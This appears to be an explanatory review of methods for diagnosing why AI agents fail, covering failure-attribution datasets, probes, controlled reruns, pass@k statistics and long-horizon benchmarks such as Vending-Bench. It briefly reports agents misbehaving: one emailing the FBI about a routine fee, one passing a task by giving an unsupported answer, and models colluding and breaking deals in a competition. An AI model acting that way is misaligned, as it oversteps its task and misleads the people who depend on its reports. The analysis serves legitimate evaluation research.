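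Many failures have no point of no return. An agent that gives up halfway could usually still have finished the task. Naagarajan and Streif found a verifiable point of no return in only 66 of 596 failures on τ-Bench (11.1%). With the same agent, the share was 36.4% on airline tasks and 2.3% on retail tasks. For the remaining failures, they labelled the moment the agent gave up, by convention.

### Who&When

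Zhang and colleagues built a dataset called Who&When to test whether language models can find decisive errors. It contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems that tried to answer questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, and from AssistantBench. An algorithm assembled most of these systems, creating a separate team of agents for each question. The other failures came from Magentic-One, a hand-designed system. Transcripts average 9 steps for the algorithm's teams and 29 for Magentic-One.

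Three experts labelled the failures. They divided up the transcripts and, for each one, recorded the responsible agent, the decisive step, the reason and whether they were certain. They discussed the uncertain cases until they agreed, then checked one another's work. The work took about 84 hours in total, or roughly 27 minutes per failure. This included visiting websites that an agent had used, to find out whether it had overlooked the information or the information wasn't there.

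The experts were initially uncertain about 15% to 30% of their labels, depending on the person. They resolved these cases by discussion, but another group might have resolved some of them differently, so a judge that disagrees with a label isn't necessarily wrong.

Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of using a language model as the judge. In the first, the model read the whole transcript at once, which is hard when the transcript is long. In the second, it went through the transcript step by step and stopped at the first mistake, which may be a harmless typing error. In the third, it repeatedly narrowed the search to one half of the remaining transcript, but it couldn't go back if it chose the wrong half.

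The best scores were 53.5% for naming the responsible agent and 14.2% for naming the step. Some methods did worse than random guessing. The agent is easier to name because there are fewer agents than steps, and a judge can pick the wrong step but still name the right agent.

An approximate answer would be useful if it reliably led a reader to the right part of the transcript. *DeFA* (2026) reports that step-by-step judging named the exact step in 22% to 27% of Who&When's transcripts and came within three steps in about 60%. Most of that 60% could come from luck. If the error is equally likely to be at any step, a random guess will fall within three steps of it about 63% of the time in a nine-step transcript and about 23% of the time in a 29-step one. With 126 short transcripts and 58 long ones, random guessing would score around 50% overall. This is a rough estimate because it treats every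 short transcript as having nine steps and every long one as having 29, the average for each group.

Later datasets try to improve on Who&When. *CatchBench* (2026) describes one with 12,326 transcripts in which researchers deliberately introduced the error, so they know where it is without asking experts. However, an introduced error may not resemble the errors agents make on their own. AgentErrorBench has 200 failures that experts labelled, and TraceElephant provides fuller records of what the agents received and did.

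### Better judges in 2026

In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on Who&When in October, giving each model the transcript one step at a time.

| Model | Right step, short transcripts | Right step, long transcripts | Right agent, short transcripts | Right agent, long transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
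| GPT-5.6 Terra | 52.4% | 35.7% | 65.1% | 67.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 50.8% | 35.7% | 66.7% | 82.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.8% | 25.0% | 61.9% | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.0% | 39.3% | 61.9% | 78.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42.9% | 28.6% | 57.1% | 67.9% |

The best model for the short transcripts identified the right step in about 52% of them, and the best for the long ones in about 39%. When Zhang and colleagues introduced the dataset in 2025, they reported step scores of 25.5% for the short transcripts and 8.8% for the long ones. The improvement is too large to dismiss, although the tests weren't identical and newer models may have seen the public dataset in training.

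The percentages fit test sets of about 63 short and 28 long transcripts. The top scores would then be 33 out of 63 (95% confidence interval roughly 40% to 64%) and 11 out of 28 (roughly 24% to 58%). Claude Opus 4.8 beat Claude Opus 5 by just one of the long transcripts, so the table can't show which model is the best judge.

A judge should also do better than someone who always names the same position without reading the transcript. Naagarajan and Streif calculated that on Who&When, always choosing the first step is right for 16% of the short transcripts, and always choosing the last is right for 12% of the long ones. Zhang and colleagues' best result on the long transcripts was below 12%. The best scores in October 2026 are well above both figures, so guessing by position is unlikely to explain them.

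On other datasets, a step's position can predict the label much better. On three sets of τ-Bench failures, always naming the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time, because most of the agents had given up and the label marked the point where they did. GPT-4o did worse than this rule because it tended to name an earlier cause. When Naagarajan and Streif told another model, Mistral-Small-24B, to name the point where the agent gave up, its score rose from 41% to 85% on one set and from 5% to 31% on another. Much of its apparent error had come from applying a different definition of "decisive". An evaluator who asks a model to find the decisive step should therefore define the term in the prompt.

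### Information inside small models

Zheng and colleagues also asked whether models that perform badly as judges still contain the information they need. They used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input. They recorded the activations at the final token of each step in a transcript and trained the probe on labelled failures to tell the decisive step from the others. The probe then scored every step in each new transcript, and they took the highest-scoring step as its answer.

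The probes did much better than the same models' written answers. The table gives the share of decisive steps found for four of the seven small models, using the best of three prompting methods for each.

| Model | Short: prompt | Short: probe | Short: graft | Long: prompt | Long: probe | Long: graft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 23.8% | 36.5% | 38.1% | 10.7% | 25.0% | 28.6% |
| Qwen 7B | 14.3% | 47.6% | 30.2% | 7.1% | 28.6% | 10.7% |
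| Llama 3B | 22.2% | 46.0% | 34.9% | 7.1% | 28.6% | 25.0% |
| Gemma 4B | 11.1% | 44.4% | 22.2% | 7.1% | 21.4% | 17.9% |

The "graft" columns refer to a method for getting the information into the answer. Zheng and colleagues looked for attention heads (small components that draw information from earlier text) that usually attended to the decisive step, and for heads that strongly influenced which step number the model wrote. When the model was about to answer, they took a vote among the first group of heads and strengthened the winning number through the second group. This beat prompting for every small model but did worse than the probe in most cases.

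Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models contain more information about the failure than their answers show. That may be right, but the comparison favours the probes. The probes were trained on examples of what Who&When's experts had marked as decisive, while the prompted models had only the instructions. The researchers also used labelled examples to choose the heads for grafting. Since explaining the labelling convention improved Mistral's score so much, some of the difference may come from learning that convention. Training a similar classifier only on each step's position would help separate these explanations.

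The best probe scores, 47.6% and 28.6%, are below the 52.4% and 39.3% that stronger models reached through prompting. The test sets are so small that each gap is only about three transcripts. For now, an evaluator with access to a strong model has little to gain from probing a small one. Only the developers of the strong models can check whether those models' activations also contain information missing from their answers, because a probe needs access to the activations.

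### Finding the step without step labels

Expert labels are expensive, but evaluators usually have plenty of runs that they know failed. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SOAP, a method that learns from such runs. Even a failed run consists mostly of ordinary steps, so SOAP treats a step that doesn't fit the usual patterns as suspicious.

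SOAP uses an open language model to turn each step into a list of numbers, then finds the main directions in which the steps of many failed runs vary. It ignores the strongest directions if they mostly reflect things like writing style, and the weakest if they are mostly noise. A step gets a high score when it aligns only weakly with the remaining directions.

A high score alone would often identify the wrong step, because the consequences of an error can look stranger than the error. In one Who&When transcript, a wrong click at step 12 took the browser to an irrelevant page, and the agent spent the later steps trying to recover. SOAP therefore passes some of the suspicion back to earlier steps:

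new score = own score + γ × (average score of the later steps that depend on it).

The average gives more weight to later steps that depend more strongly on the earlier one, and SOAP estimates this dependence from the model's attention. SOAP multiplies the average by γ, a number between 0 and 1, and adds the result to the earlier step's score. Suppose a wrong click scores 2 and the final step, a conspicuous error that depends on the click, scores 3. With γ = 0.5, the click's score rises to 2 + 0.5 × 3 = 3.5. The final step stays at 3 because nothing comes after it, so the method now picks the click.

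With a model of 9 billion parameters, SOAP found the decisive step in 47.6% of Who&When's short transcripts and 34.5% of the long ones. The best competing method that used the same model scored 39.7% and 21.8%. But on one part of TraceElephant, SOAP scored 23.2%, while a prompting method with GPT-4o scored 28.3%.

SOAP also needs some step labels in practice. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues used a fifth of the labelled transcripts to choose γ, the directions and other settings. Because the last step gains nothing from later ones, the method tends to favour earlier steps. This suits a dataset in which an early mistake causes later trouble, but the method would probably work badly on the τ-Bench failures, where the labelled step is usually the last.

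Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, score steps in another way. Developers usually train a model further by rewarding good results, and this makes some actions more likely than they were before. For an action a in a situation s, the method calculates

β log (P_after(a | s) / P_before(a | s)),

where the two probabilities come from the model after and before that training, and β is a positive constant. A low score means that the training made the action less likely, which suggests that the action was a poor one. Oh and colleagues report that this came close to the accuracy of a method trained specifically to find errors in Who&When. Evaluators need both versions of the model, which most developers don't release, but they can use a public pair of models to score another agent's transcript.

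Other researchers look for a region of the transcript instead of a single step. *RecordRoute* (2026) mentions a method that returns a region calibrated to contain the error with a chosen probability. A region seems more useful in practice, because even the best judges miss the exact step in around half of short transcripts and more than half of long ones, so a person has to read the surrounding steps anyway. Reading backwards from the step the judge names makes sense, because that step may be a consequence of an earlier mistake.

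## Testing an explanation by running the agent again

When an evaluator finds a step that seems to explain the failure, other explanations may fit the transcript too. To test an explanation, the evaluator changes the suspected cause and runs the agent again. A single successful rerun proves little, because the agent might have succeeded on a second attempt without the change.

### How much chance can explain

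In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) found that an agent's failure is often bad luck. They were looking for failures to study, and had Qwen 3.8 Flash, a small model, calculate compensation for late deliveries in a simulated online shop. It passed 92% of 210 first attempts. When they repeated the tasks it had failed, it failed at least two out of three attempts in only three cases. They then restored those three runs to a point partway through and let the agent continue from its own original action. It succeeded in 60% to 80% of the continuations.

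Evaluators describe this variation with two measures. pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If the runs are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k.

An agent that succeeds 80% of the time will almost certainly pass at least one of five runs, but it will also fail at least one of them about 67% of the time.

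In practice p is unknown, so evaluators estimate both measures from n runs with c successes:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and it is zero when b is larger than a. The pass^k formula gives the share of groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. If an agent passes 8 of 10 runs, 56 of the 252 possible groups of five contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^5 is 22%. Substituting the observed 80% for p in p^5 would give 33%, but this method overestimates pass^5 on average.

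Pass@5, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds, and pass^5, the chance that all five do, can distinguish agents with the same average score. If one agent always passes half its tasks and always fails the rest, while another has a 50% chance of passing each task on any attempt, both average 50%. The consistent agent has a pass@5 and a pass^5 of 50%, while the erratic one has a pass@5 of 97% and a pass^5 of 3%. An evaluator should look for a missing ability or a broken task in the consistent agent's failures, and for a cause of unreliability in the erratic one's.

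Even a task that an agent has never passed may be within its reach. To see how far ten failures in a row limit the true success rate, find the rate at which such a streak would still happen 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^10 = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 0.26.

After three failures in a row, the one-sided 95% upper bound on an agent's success rate is 63%, and after forty it is 7%. The UK AI Security Institute gave each model ten attempts at each hacking task. Even if a model had never refused, ten failures couldn't have ruled out that it would solve the task one time in five.

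### Small errors over long tasks

If an agent's errors are independent and it gets each step right 99% of the time, it will complete 100 steps without an error in about 37% of runs (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). To do so in 80% of runs, it would have to get about 99.8% of steps right. A long task can therefore produce many failures with no common cause beyond a small error rate.

This calculation assumes that every error causes the run to fail, but many don't. *MASIF* (Huang, Narechania and Sinha, 2026) used a language model to look for local mistakes in 1,828 transcripts from systems of several cooperating agents, and found at least one in 54.3% of the successful runs. The agents had corrected some of these mistakes and worked around others. If an agent recovers from nine errors out of ten, its success rate over 100 steps rises from 37% to about 90%. Errors may also cluster, since one mistake can lead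 to others.

METR's results for Claude Opus 4.5 from late 2025 show how far reliability can lag behind peak ability. On one suite of tasks, the model's 50% time horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, but its 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds four times in five, was 27 minutes. (Newer models have longer horizons.) If the agent had had a constant chance of a fatal error per minute, its 80% horizon would have been about a third of its 50% horizon, or 93 minutes.

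The comparison is rough because METR takes both horizons from one fitted curve, but it suggests that the agent failed some short tasks for reasons that had little to do with their length. The accumulation of errors over time is therefore a weak explanation for failing a half-hour task.

### Changing one thing

A controlled rerun has two arms, and the evaluator runs each many times. The evaluator changes the suspected cause in one arm and otherwise keeps the model version, prompt, tools, budget and starting state the same in both. The original failure can't serve as the unchanged arm, because the evaluator picked that run for having failed. It also helps to alternate between the arms, in case the provider replaces the model halfway through.

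*AgentRewind* (2026) describes a careful comparison of this kind, which tests whether agents recover better if they can return to an earlier point in a run. Agents in both arms start from identical copies of a failed state and get the same record of the failure, but only those in one arm can go back.

Suppose an airline agent keeps failing to cancel bookings, and the evaluator suspects that it doesn't know which date format the tool accepts. (The numbers here are invented.) The evaluator runs the agent 20 times with the original prompt and 20 times with a line that gives the format. It succeeds 4 times without the line and 13 times with it, a difference of 45 percentage points. The usual approximate 95% interval is

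(0.65 − 0.20) ± 1.96 × √(0.20 × 0.80 / 20 + 0.65 × 0.35 / 20) ≈ 0.45 ± 0.27,

or about 18 to 72 points. The line almost certainly helps, although the size of its effect is very uncertain. With only five runs in each arm, one success against three would give an interval from −15 to 95 points, which is hardly worth reporting.

The date format also can't be the whole explanation, because the agent still failed 7 of the 20 runs in which it had the format. The result doesn't prove that the run that started the investigation failed because of a date, so the evaluator still has to find the rejected date in that run's transcript.

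Before comparing the arms, it's worth confirming that the change did what it was meant to do. In *EDGE* (2026), one judge assesses an edit's effect on later errors only after another has checked that the edit removed the suspected error.

### Editing a failed run and resuming it

To test whether a particular step caused a failure, the evaluator can restore the run to the moment before that step, edit the step and let the agent continue. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) automates this for multi-agent systems. It splits a failed run into sections, each with a plan and the steps that carry it out. A language model guesses what went wrong in each section and rewrites the plan or an instruction at that point. The system then runs from the edit three separate times.

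A guess counts as validated if at least two of the three continuations succeed. It counts as refuted if fewer than two succeed and, in at least two, the agents carried out the edited instruction but made little or no further progress. If they did make further progress, the guess is partly validated. Any other result is inconclusive.

| Tasks | Sections edited | Continuations that succeeded | Validated | Partly validated | Refuted | Inconclusive |
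|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | 72 | 17.6% | 15.3% | 4.2% | 13.9% | 66.7% |
| GAIA, all levels | 99 | 17.6% | 16.2% | 5.1% | 21.2% | 57.6% |
| GAIA, easiest level | 63 | 27.5% | 34.9% | 12.7% | 23.8% | 28.6% |

Across the three sets, the reruns refuted 46 of 234 guesses, or about 20%. In one case, the model guessed that a browsing agent couldn't find a data file, although the agent had already opened it. When the agent was told to open the file, it did so and still failed the task.

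More than half of the guesses were inconclusive, often because the agents couldn't do what the edit required. One edit called for the browsing agent to jump to the bottom of a page, which it had no tool to do. After Ma and colleagues added the tool and improved the handling of PDF files, the method solved three cases that had been inconclusive. After an inconclusive result, the evaluator may therefore need to go back and check the scaffold.

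An evaluator who has no correction to propose can have the agent redo a step. Shah (2026) points out in *Causal Agent Replay* that the agent then also redoes every later step, so redoing an early, harmless step can appear to fix the failure. Shah therefore picks the latest step at which another try still makes a clear difference to the outcome.

### What happens without the edit

Ma and colleagues reported their highest success rate, 49%, for a system called MathChat on GSMPlus, a set of maths word problems. That figure includes any runs that would have succeeded without an edit. Huang and colleagues later tested MathChat on the same benchmark with an unedited comparison, in which the system continued from its original mistake. They did the same for six other combinations of system and benchmark, using 50 failed runs for each.

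| System and benchmark | Rescued without the edit | Rescued with the edit | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT, MMLU | 1.0% | 47.2% | +46.2 (33.0 to 60.0) |
| MathChat, MMLU | 1.0% | 42.0% | +41.0 (28.6 to 53.8) |
| ChatDev, MMLU | 8.0% | 35.8% | +27.8 (15.8 to 39.9) |
| MathChat, OlympiadBench | 28.0% | 51.0% | +23.0 (7.9 to 38.4) |
| MathChat, GSMPlus | 42.1% | 49.4% | +7.3 (−3.0 to 17.7) |
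| Magentic-One, GAIA | 2.7% | 7.6% | +4.9 (−2.9 to 12.8) |
| MrlX, BrowseComp-Plus | 9.5% | 5.8% | −3.7 (−11.0 to 2.5) |

On GSMPlus, most of the rescues happened without any edit. The two groups may have used different models, so subtracting 42.1% from the 49% in *DoVer* wouldn't be valid, but that 49% is no longer strong evidence that the guesses were right. In the top four rows, however, the edits clearly had an effect that luck can't explain.

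Canale and Soulis build this control into their scoring. They gave 13 models the transcripts of 62 persistent failures by small agents, and asked each model to choose one step in each transcript and replace the agent's action there. The agent then continued five times from the replacement and five times from its original action at the same step. With the replacements chosen by Grok 4.7, the highest scorer, the agent succeeded in 55.8% of continuations, 51.3 percentage points more than with its original actions.

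Subtracting the control's success rate can reverse the order of two models. Claude Fable 5.1's replacements succeeded more often than Claude Opus 5.5's (47.7% against 45.5%), but Fable tended to choose steps from which the agent often recovered by itself. After the subtraction, Opus led by 42.9 points to 36.1. This isn't evidence that Opus is better at diagnosing failures, because none of the differences between the 13 models was significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

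Restarting both arms at the same step matters because the choice of step can itself change the success rate. The agents rarely recovered from the 62 failures when they restarted at their first irreversible action, such as a refund, succeeding 3.5% of the time on average. When Canale and Soulis restarted the same runs at random steps, without changing anything, the agents succeeded 27.7% of the time.

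Restarting from the beginning is a weaker test, because the agent may never reach the situation in which it failed. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) restarted 536 failed runs of multi-agent systems on web tasks. They set the model's temperature, which controls how random its choices are, to zero, but a fresh run still reproduced the original failure only 68% of the time. Up to three fresh runs rescued 6.9% of the failures, while a single edit at a step with visible symptoms rescued 20.2%. An intervention at a random step, without information about symptoms, rescued 3.7%.

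An agent that succeeded once can also fail by chance when it is run again. Luan and colleagues reran 54 successful runs three times each, and 85 of the 162 reruns failed. An evaluator who tests a fix on a few runs could easily mistakenly conclude that the fix had broken something.

Restoring a run can introduce differences too. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, tested this in a simulated environment whose tools fail at random. They used a fixed script instead of a model, so any difference had to come from the environment. For each of 24 saved states, the restored copies all matched one another. But they differed from the original run for 9 of the states when tools failed 5% of the time, and for 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

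The saved states had left out the random-number generator's position, so the tools failed at different moments than in the original run. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved the position too, all 24 matched. The differences never changed the final verdict, and nobody has measured how much they affect agents run by a model. To catch such a fault, the evaluator has to compare an unedited restored copy with the original run, not just with other copies.

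### Two causes at once

A correct explanation can fail the test. Suppose the airline agent misreads the cancellation policy and also writes dates in a format the tool rejects, and either mistake alone would prevent the cancellation.

| | Date format not corrected | Date format corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Policy reading not corrected | Fails | Fails |
| Policy reading corrected | Fails | Succeeds |

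If an agent makes two mistakes and either alone would cause the failure, an evaluator who corrects one at a time will reject both explanations, although both are right. *DoVer* may count some correct guesses as refuted for this reason. To find out, the evaluator has to run all four combinations of correcting or keeping each mistake. Three suspected causes give eight combinations, and each further cause doubles the number. Canale and Soulis report that for 5 of their 62 failures, no single replacement from any model rescued the run, and they suggest that some failures combine several independent mistakes.

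In other cases a run fails only if two mistakes occur together. An agent might pick the wrong booking and then skip the check that would have caught it. Correcting either mistake prevents the failure, so each looks fully responsible. Shah divides responsibility using the Shapley value, which averages how much each mistake raises the chance of failure over every order in which the mistakes could be added. In an artificial example with two equally responsible steps, the method gave them scores of 0.44 and 0.45.

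That is a fair way to share blame, but it can't guide a repair by itself. Two mistakes get half the blame each whether either one alone is enough to cause the failure or the failure needs both. The developer has to fix both mistakes in the first case, but only one in the second. The table of four combinations distinguishes the two cases without any special method. Shah has tested the Shapley calculation only on artificial models whose causes he planted himself.

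Ma and colleagues found a related problem when they rechecked 29 GAIA failures from the Who&When dataset. In nine of them, the agents had tried several plans, and each plan could contain its own mistake, so it doesn't make much sense to ask for the one decisive error.

### Repairs that hand over the answer

An edit may make a run succeed by doing the agent's work for it. In one of Canale and Soulis's cases, an agent that had to compensate a customer for late deliveries failed because its e-mail to the customer was missing or incomplete. Nine of the 13 models replaced that step with an e-mail they wrote. The agent then succeeded in at least four of five continuations, compared with one of five when it continued from its own e-mail.

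Claude Fable 5.1 instead went back nine steps and had the agent look up an order. The agent then succeeded three times out of five, whereas it never succeeded without the lookup. Replacement e-mails lead to success more often, but they mainly show which piece of work was missing. The lookup is better evidence about the agent, which still had to use the information and finish the job.

Canale and Soulis delete or shorten any free text in the replacement action so that the models can't use it to send the agent advice. They deliberately allow a replacement that performs the correct action outright, because they want to measure whether a repair works.

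The same doubt applies to the large gains in *MASIF*. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the corrections, and the three largest gains came on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, where a corrected line of reasoning may come close to stating the answer.

As a precaution, evaluators can try the same kind of help on a similar task with a different answer. They can also test edits that shouldn't work. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe a method, REFLECT, that also inserts a meaningless message and a repair at the wrong step. If those edits fix as many runs as the real repair, the real repair's success doesn't support the diagnosis.

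The evaluator should also read the successful reruns, because an agent can pass without overcoming the problem it had in the original run. In one task that Luan and colleagues used, the agents had to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve over ten years. They couldn't get the weather records in the original run or in any rerun. In one rerun they answered 30% and said they had based it on general weather patterns. The grader accepted the answer, which changed the score from fail to pass.

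### Explanations chosen after many attempts

An evaluator who tries enough explanations will find one that seems to work. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of recovering when rerun from any step of a ten-step run, and the evaluator tries three useless edits at each step. The chance that at least one of the 30 reruns succeeds is 1 − 0.95^30, or about 79%.

*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) uses a rule with this weakness. The method proposes three corrections for each step and calls the step responsible if any of them turns failure into success. By this standard, it repaired 555 of 1,299 failures (42.7%). It ran the result only for the 201 repairs on a programming benchmark. For the other 354, on maths, web search and medical questions, it predicted whether the correction would have worked.

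A high repair rate also doesn't necessarily mean a good diagnosis, because a complete rewrite can fix a program without identifying what was wrong with it. On the programming tasks, asking the model to revise its whole answer repaired 80.3% of the failures, compared with 41.2% for Bonagiri and colleagues' step-by-step method.

*DoVer* requires two successes out of three, which is stricter but still leaves room for luck. If an agent would succeed in 20% of continuations without help, a worthless edit passes that test about 10% of the time. Runs on GAIA tasks average four sections across all levels, and if a worthless edit is tried in each of four sections, the chance that at least one passes is 36%.

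An evaluator who tries several explanations should choose one using one set of runs and test it on another. If the date format was the fifth explanation the evaluator tried for the airline agent's failure, then it was chosen partly because of the 13 successes out of 20, and that result probably overstates its effect. The evaluator should run the agent again, with and without the date format change, and report only the new result.

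## Failures that stay unexplained

Some failures remain unexplained after all these checks. The verdict is right, the set-up seems fair, the agent was trying, and changing the suspected cause makes no difference when the agent runs again. The evaluator may have found no cause, or several possible causes and no test to tell them apart. Sometimes an expert is sure that the agent's work is bad but can't fully say why.

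### Vending machines that stopped selling

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave agents $500 and a simulated vending machine. Each agent had to find suppliers, order goods by e-mail, set prices, pay a fee of $2 a day and instruct a second agent to restock the machine. Each task was simple, but a run could last 2,000 messages and use about 25 million tokens.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished its five runs with an average of $2,218, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. In its best run, it tracked daily sales and worked out that it sold more at weekends. In its worst run, it sold nothing, announced that the business had closed, and e-mailed the FBI to report the daily fee as a cybercrime. On average, every model stopped selling before its runs ended.

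In the transcripts, the failures usually started with a supplier's confirmation that gave an expected delivery date. The agent assumed that the goods would be there that morning, although they might arrive later in the day. When the restocking failed, the agent tried to solve a problem that didn't exist instead of waiting or checking again.

That explains the first mistake but not why the agent failed to recover from it. Memory is an obvious suspect, because the scaffold showed the model only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history. Backlund and Petersson therefore compared the day on which each model stopped selling with the day on which its memory filled up:

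| Model | Sales stopped (mean day) | Memory full (mean day) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 102 | 51 |
| o3-mini | 86 | 52 |
| GPT-4o mini | 71 | 57 |
| GPT-4o | 65 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 50 | 47 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 35 | 33 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 25 | 111 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 15 | 9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 8 | 32 |

Vending-Bench reports a correlation of only 0.17 between the day a model's memory fills and the day its performance collapses, and concludes that a growing input can't by itself explain the decline. But the low figure depends on a single model. Without Gemini 2.0 Pro, the correlation across the other eight is 0.81. Even that wouldn't show that a full memory causes collapse. A model that sends many messages per simulated day fills its memory in fewer days and also gets through fewer days before the run ends, so message rate could make both numbers low.

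Seven of the nine models went on selling after their memory was full, Sonnet for 51 days, so a full memory didn't stop them at once. But once memory is full, each new message pushes out an old one, so we would expect a delayed collapse if the agent eventually lost something it needed. When Backlund and Petersson tested GPT-4o mini with memories of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens, it did worse with a larger memory. That is some evidence against lost information as the cause, but it comes from one weak model with five runs per setting.

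Removing the daily fee, another possible cause of the failure, didn't raise GPT-4o mini's sales, and the agent tended to get stuck waiting for the next day.

None of these variations tests the misunderstanding about deliveries. An evaluator could make the goods arrive in the morning, or restore a run to just before the failed restocking and tell the agent that the goods will arrive later that day. If collapses became rare, the misunderstanding would explain most of them. If the agents collapsed over some other setback instead, the problem would be how they handle setbacks in general. In one transcript, Gemini 2.0 Flash recovered after declaring its business a failure. More than 800 messages later, it noticed the date on a delivery e-mail, had the machine restocked and made some sales.

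### What newer models show

Newer models can keep the business going for much longer. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a harder version that lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and refund demands. Andon Labs, the company behind both versions, estimates that a good human strategy would earn about $63,000. In August 2026, Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* reported that Claude Opus 5 had finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, in a version where models compete with one another. That average doesn't show whether any single run collapsed.

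Agents still deteriorate over time on similar tasks. *MerchantBench* simulates a year of running an online shop. Across 48 runs with eight models and two scaffolds, the best combination of model and scaffold reached 27.3% of the net assets that human participants achieved. Some agents gradually stopped acting, or failed to respond to delayed feedback such as refunds and bad reviews. These agents may have a different problem from an agent that writes to the FBI, so it would be premature to treat the two as the same failure.

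*AutoVend* (2026) mentions newer benchmarks that trace an agent's gains and losses to particular actions. An evaluator who traces a loss to an overpriced order knows which decision to examine, but still has to find out why the agent made it.

### Too many explanations for Claude Opus 4.8

In May 2026, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reported that Claude Opus 4.8 did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.7. In a 2026 conference talk, *Vending-Bench*, Petersson recalled that the result surprised the team so much that they first suspected their own benchmark.

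The team had several possible explanations. The model may have reasoned too much, but running it at a lower reasoning effort recovered only part of the loss. Compaction may have discarded useful details when it summarised the history. Training may also have been the cause. According to *Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward*, Anthropic had left out a component that covered business skills and robustness to adversarial agents. Petersson said this made the result less surprising to him, but he described no experiment that isolated the effect of leaving it out.

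The training explanation fits well, but compaction could also be responsible. If the missing training is responsible, Opus 4.8 should negotiate worse prices than Opus 4.7 from the first weeks of the year. If compaction is responsible, Opus 4.8 should keep up until the first summary replaces part of its history. Anyone with the transcripts could compare the prices that the two models paid before that point. A direct test of the training explanation would require Anthropic to retrain the model with the missing component. Both explanations could also be partly right.

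### Research that the experts rejected

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) studied a task with no answer key. They gave an agent the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. One question was whether changes to a language model's weights can control its personality traits. The other was how to detect when new data is making TabPFN, a model for tabular data, less accurate. The agent, Claude Opus 4.8 in the OpenClaw scaffold, had six days, $3,000 for model use and further credit for computing. An author of each original paper then reviewed the agent's paper as if for the conference.

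The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Both papers still failed clearly, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6.

The set-up had some faults. A bug in OpenClaw forced 14 resets in one run and five in the other, and the agent lost some of its context each time. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that the resets mattered much, because both runs failed in the same ways even though one had far more resets. They also repeated the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex and saw similar failures. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and had their own answers to the same questions, so they may have been harsher than other reviewers would have been.

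David Africa, who reviewed the personality paper, objected that the agent's five main traits looked hand-picked. He also objected that the agent trained the model on text typical of a trait and then measured the trait by counting typical words, which is potentially circular. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the TabPFN paper, agreed from experience that the agent's detection methods don't work, but objected to concluding from a few failed methods that no such method could work.

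The experts could identify the papers' flaws, but it's less clear why the agents failed. Both agents rejected their most ambitious ideas after small, weak experiments, and neither started again when the results were poor. Kirgis and colleagues describe this as a lack of creative problem-solving, but their co-authors disagree about the root cause. Some suspect a failure of reasoning, and others suspect "epistemic lock-in", where the agent settles on a view too early and can't abandon it. The transcripts seem to fit all of these descriptions.

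### Knowing more than one can tell

The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". We can pick out a friend's face among thousands but can't say how we do it. One objection is that a police witness can build a likeness by choosing from pictures of noses, mouths and other features. Polanyi replied that the witness still can't explain how they match the features they remember to the pictures.

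A rubric for research breaks an expert's judgement into parts that somebody else, or a language model, can check. Some benchmarks already grade research this way. Kirgis and colleagues list one, MLR-Bench, in which language models use structured rubrics to score papers on 201 topics.

Their own study gives some idea of what such a rubric would capture. The agents could send drafts to a separate AI reviewer that saw only the paper and a review form. Its final reviews raised many of the experts' objections:

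| Paper | Expert's objection | AI reviewer's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Personality | The traits look hand-picked | The traits are hand-picked and make the test too easy |
| Personality | Counting typical words may be circular | A fixed word list may measure the topic instead of the trait |
| TabPFN | A few failed methods can't rule out all others | Six failed statistics don't show that there is no advantage |
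| TabPFN | There is no original positive contribution | The result largely confirms what people already believed |

The AI reviews listed the worst problems among many minor ones without showing which mattered most, and the agents responded to all of them in much the same way, by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Nguyen, by contrast, asked for experiments on more real data but wrote that they wouldn't change his score unless the paper also had a genuinely new method. Under a simple checklist, the agent would have received credit for the extra data alone.

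A rubric could give serious faults more weight, but someone has to recognise them first. A specific criterion, such as "The traits should come from an established theory of personality", is easy to check but useless for the TabPFN paper. "The data should be well chosen" is general enough to apply to both papers, but applying it takes much of the expert's judgement. Rubrics should therefore work best for closely similar tasks, where the same faults recur.

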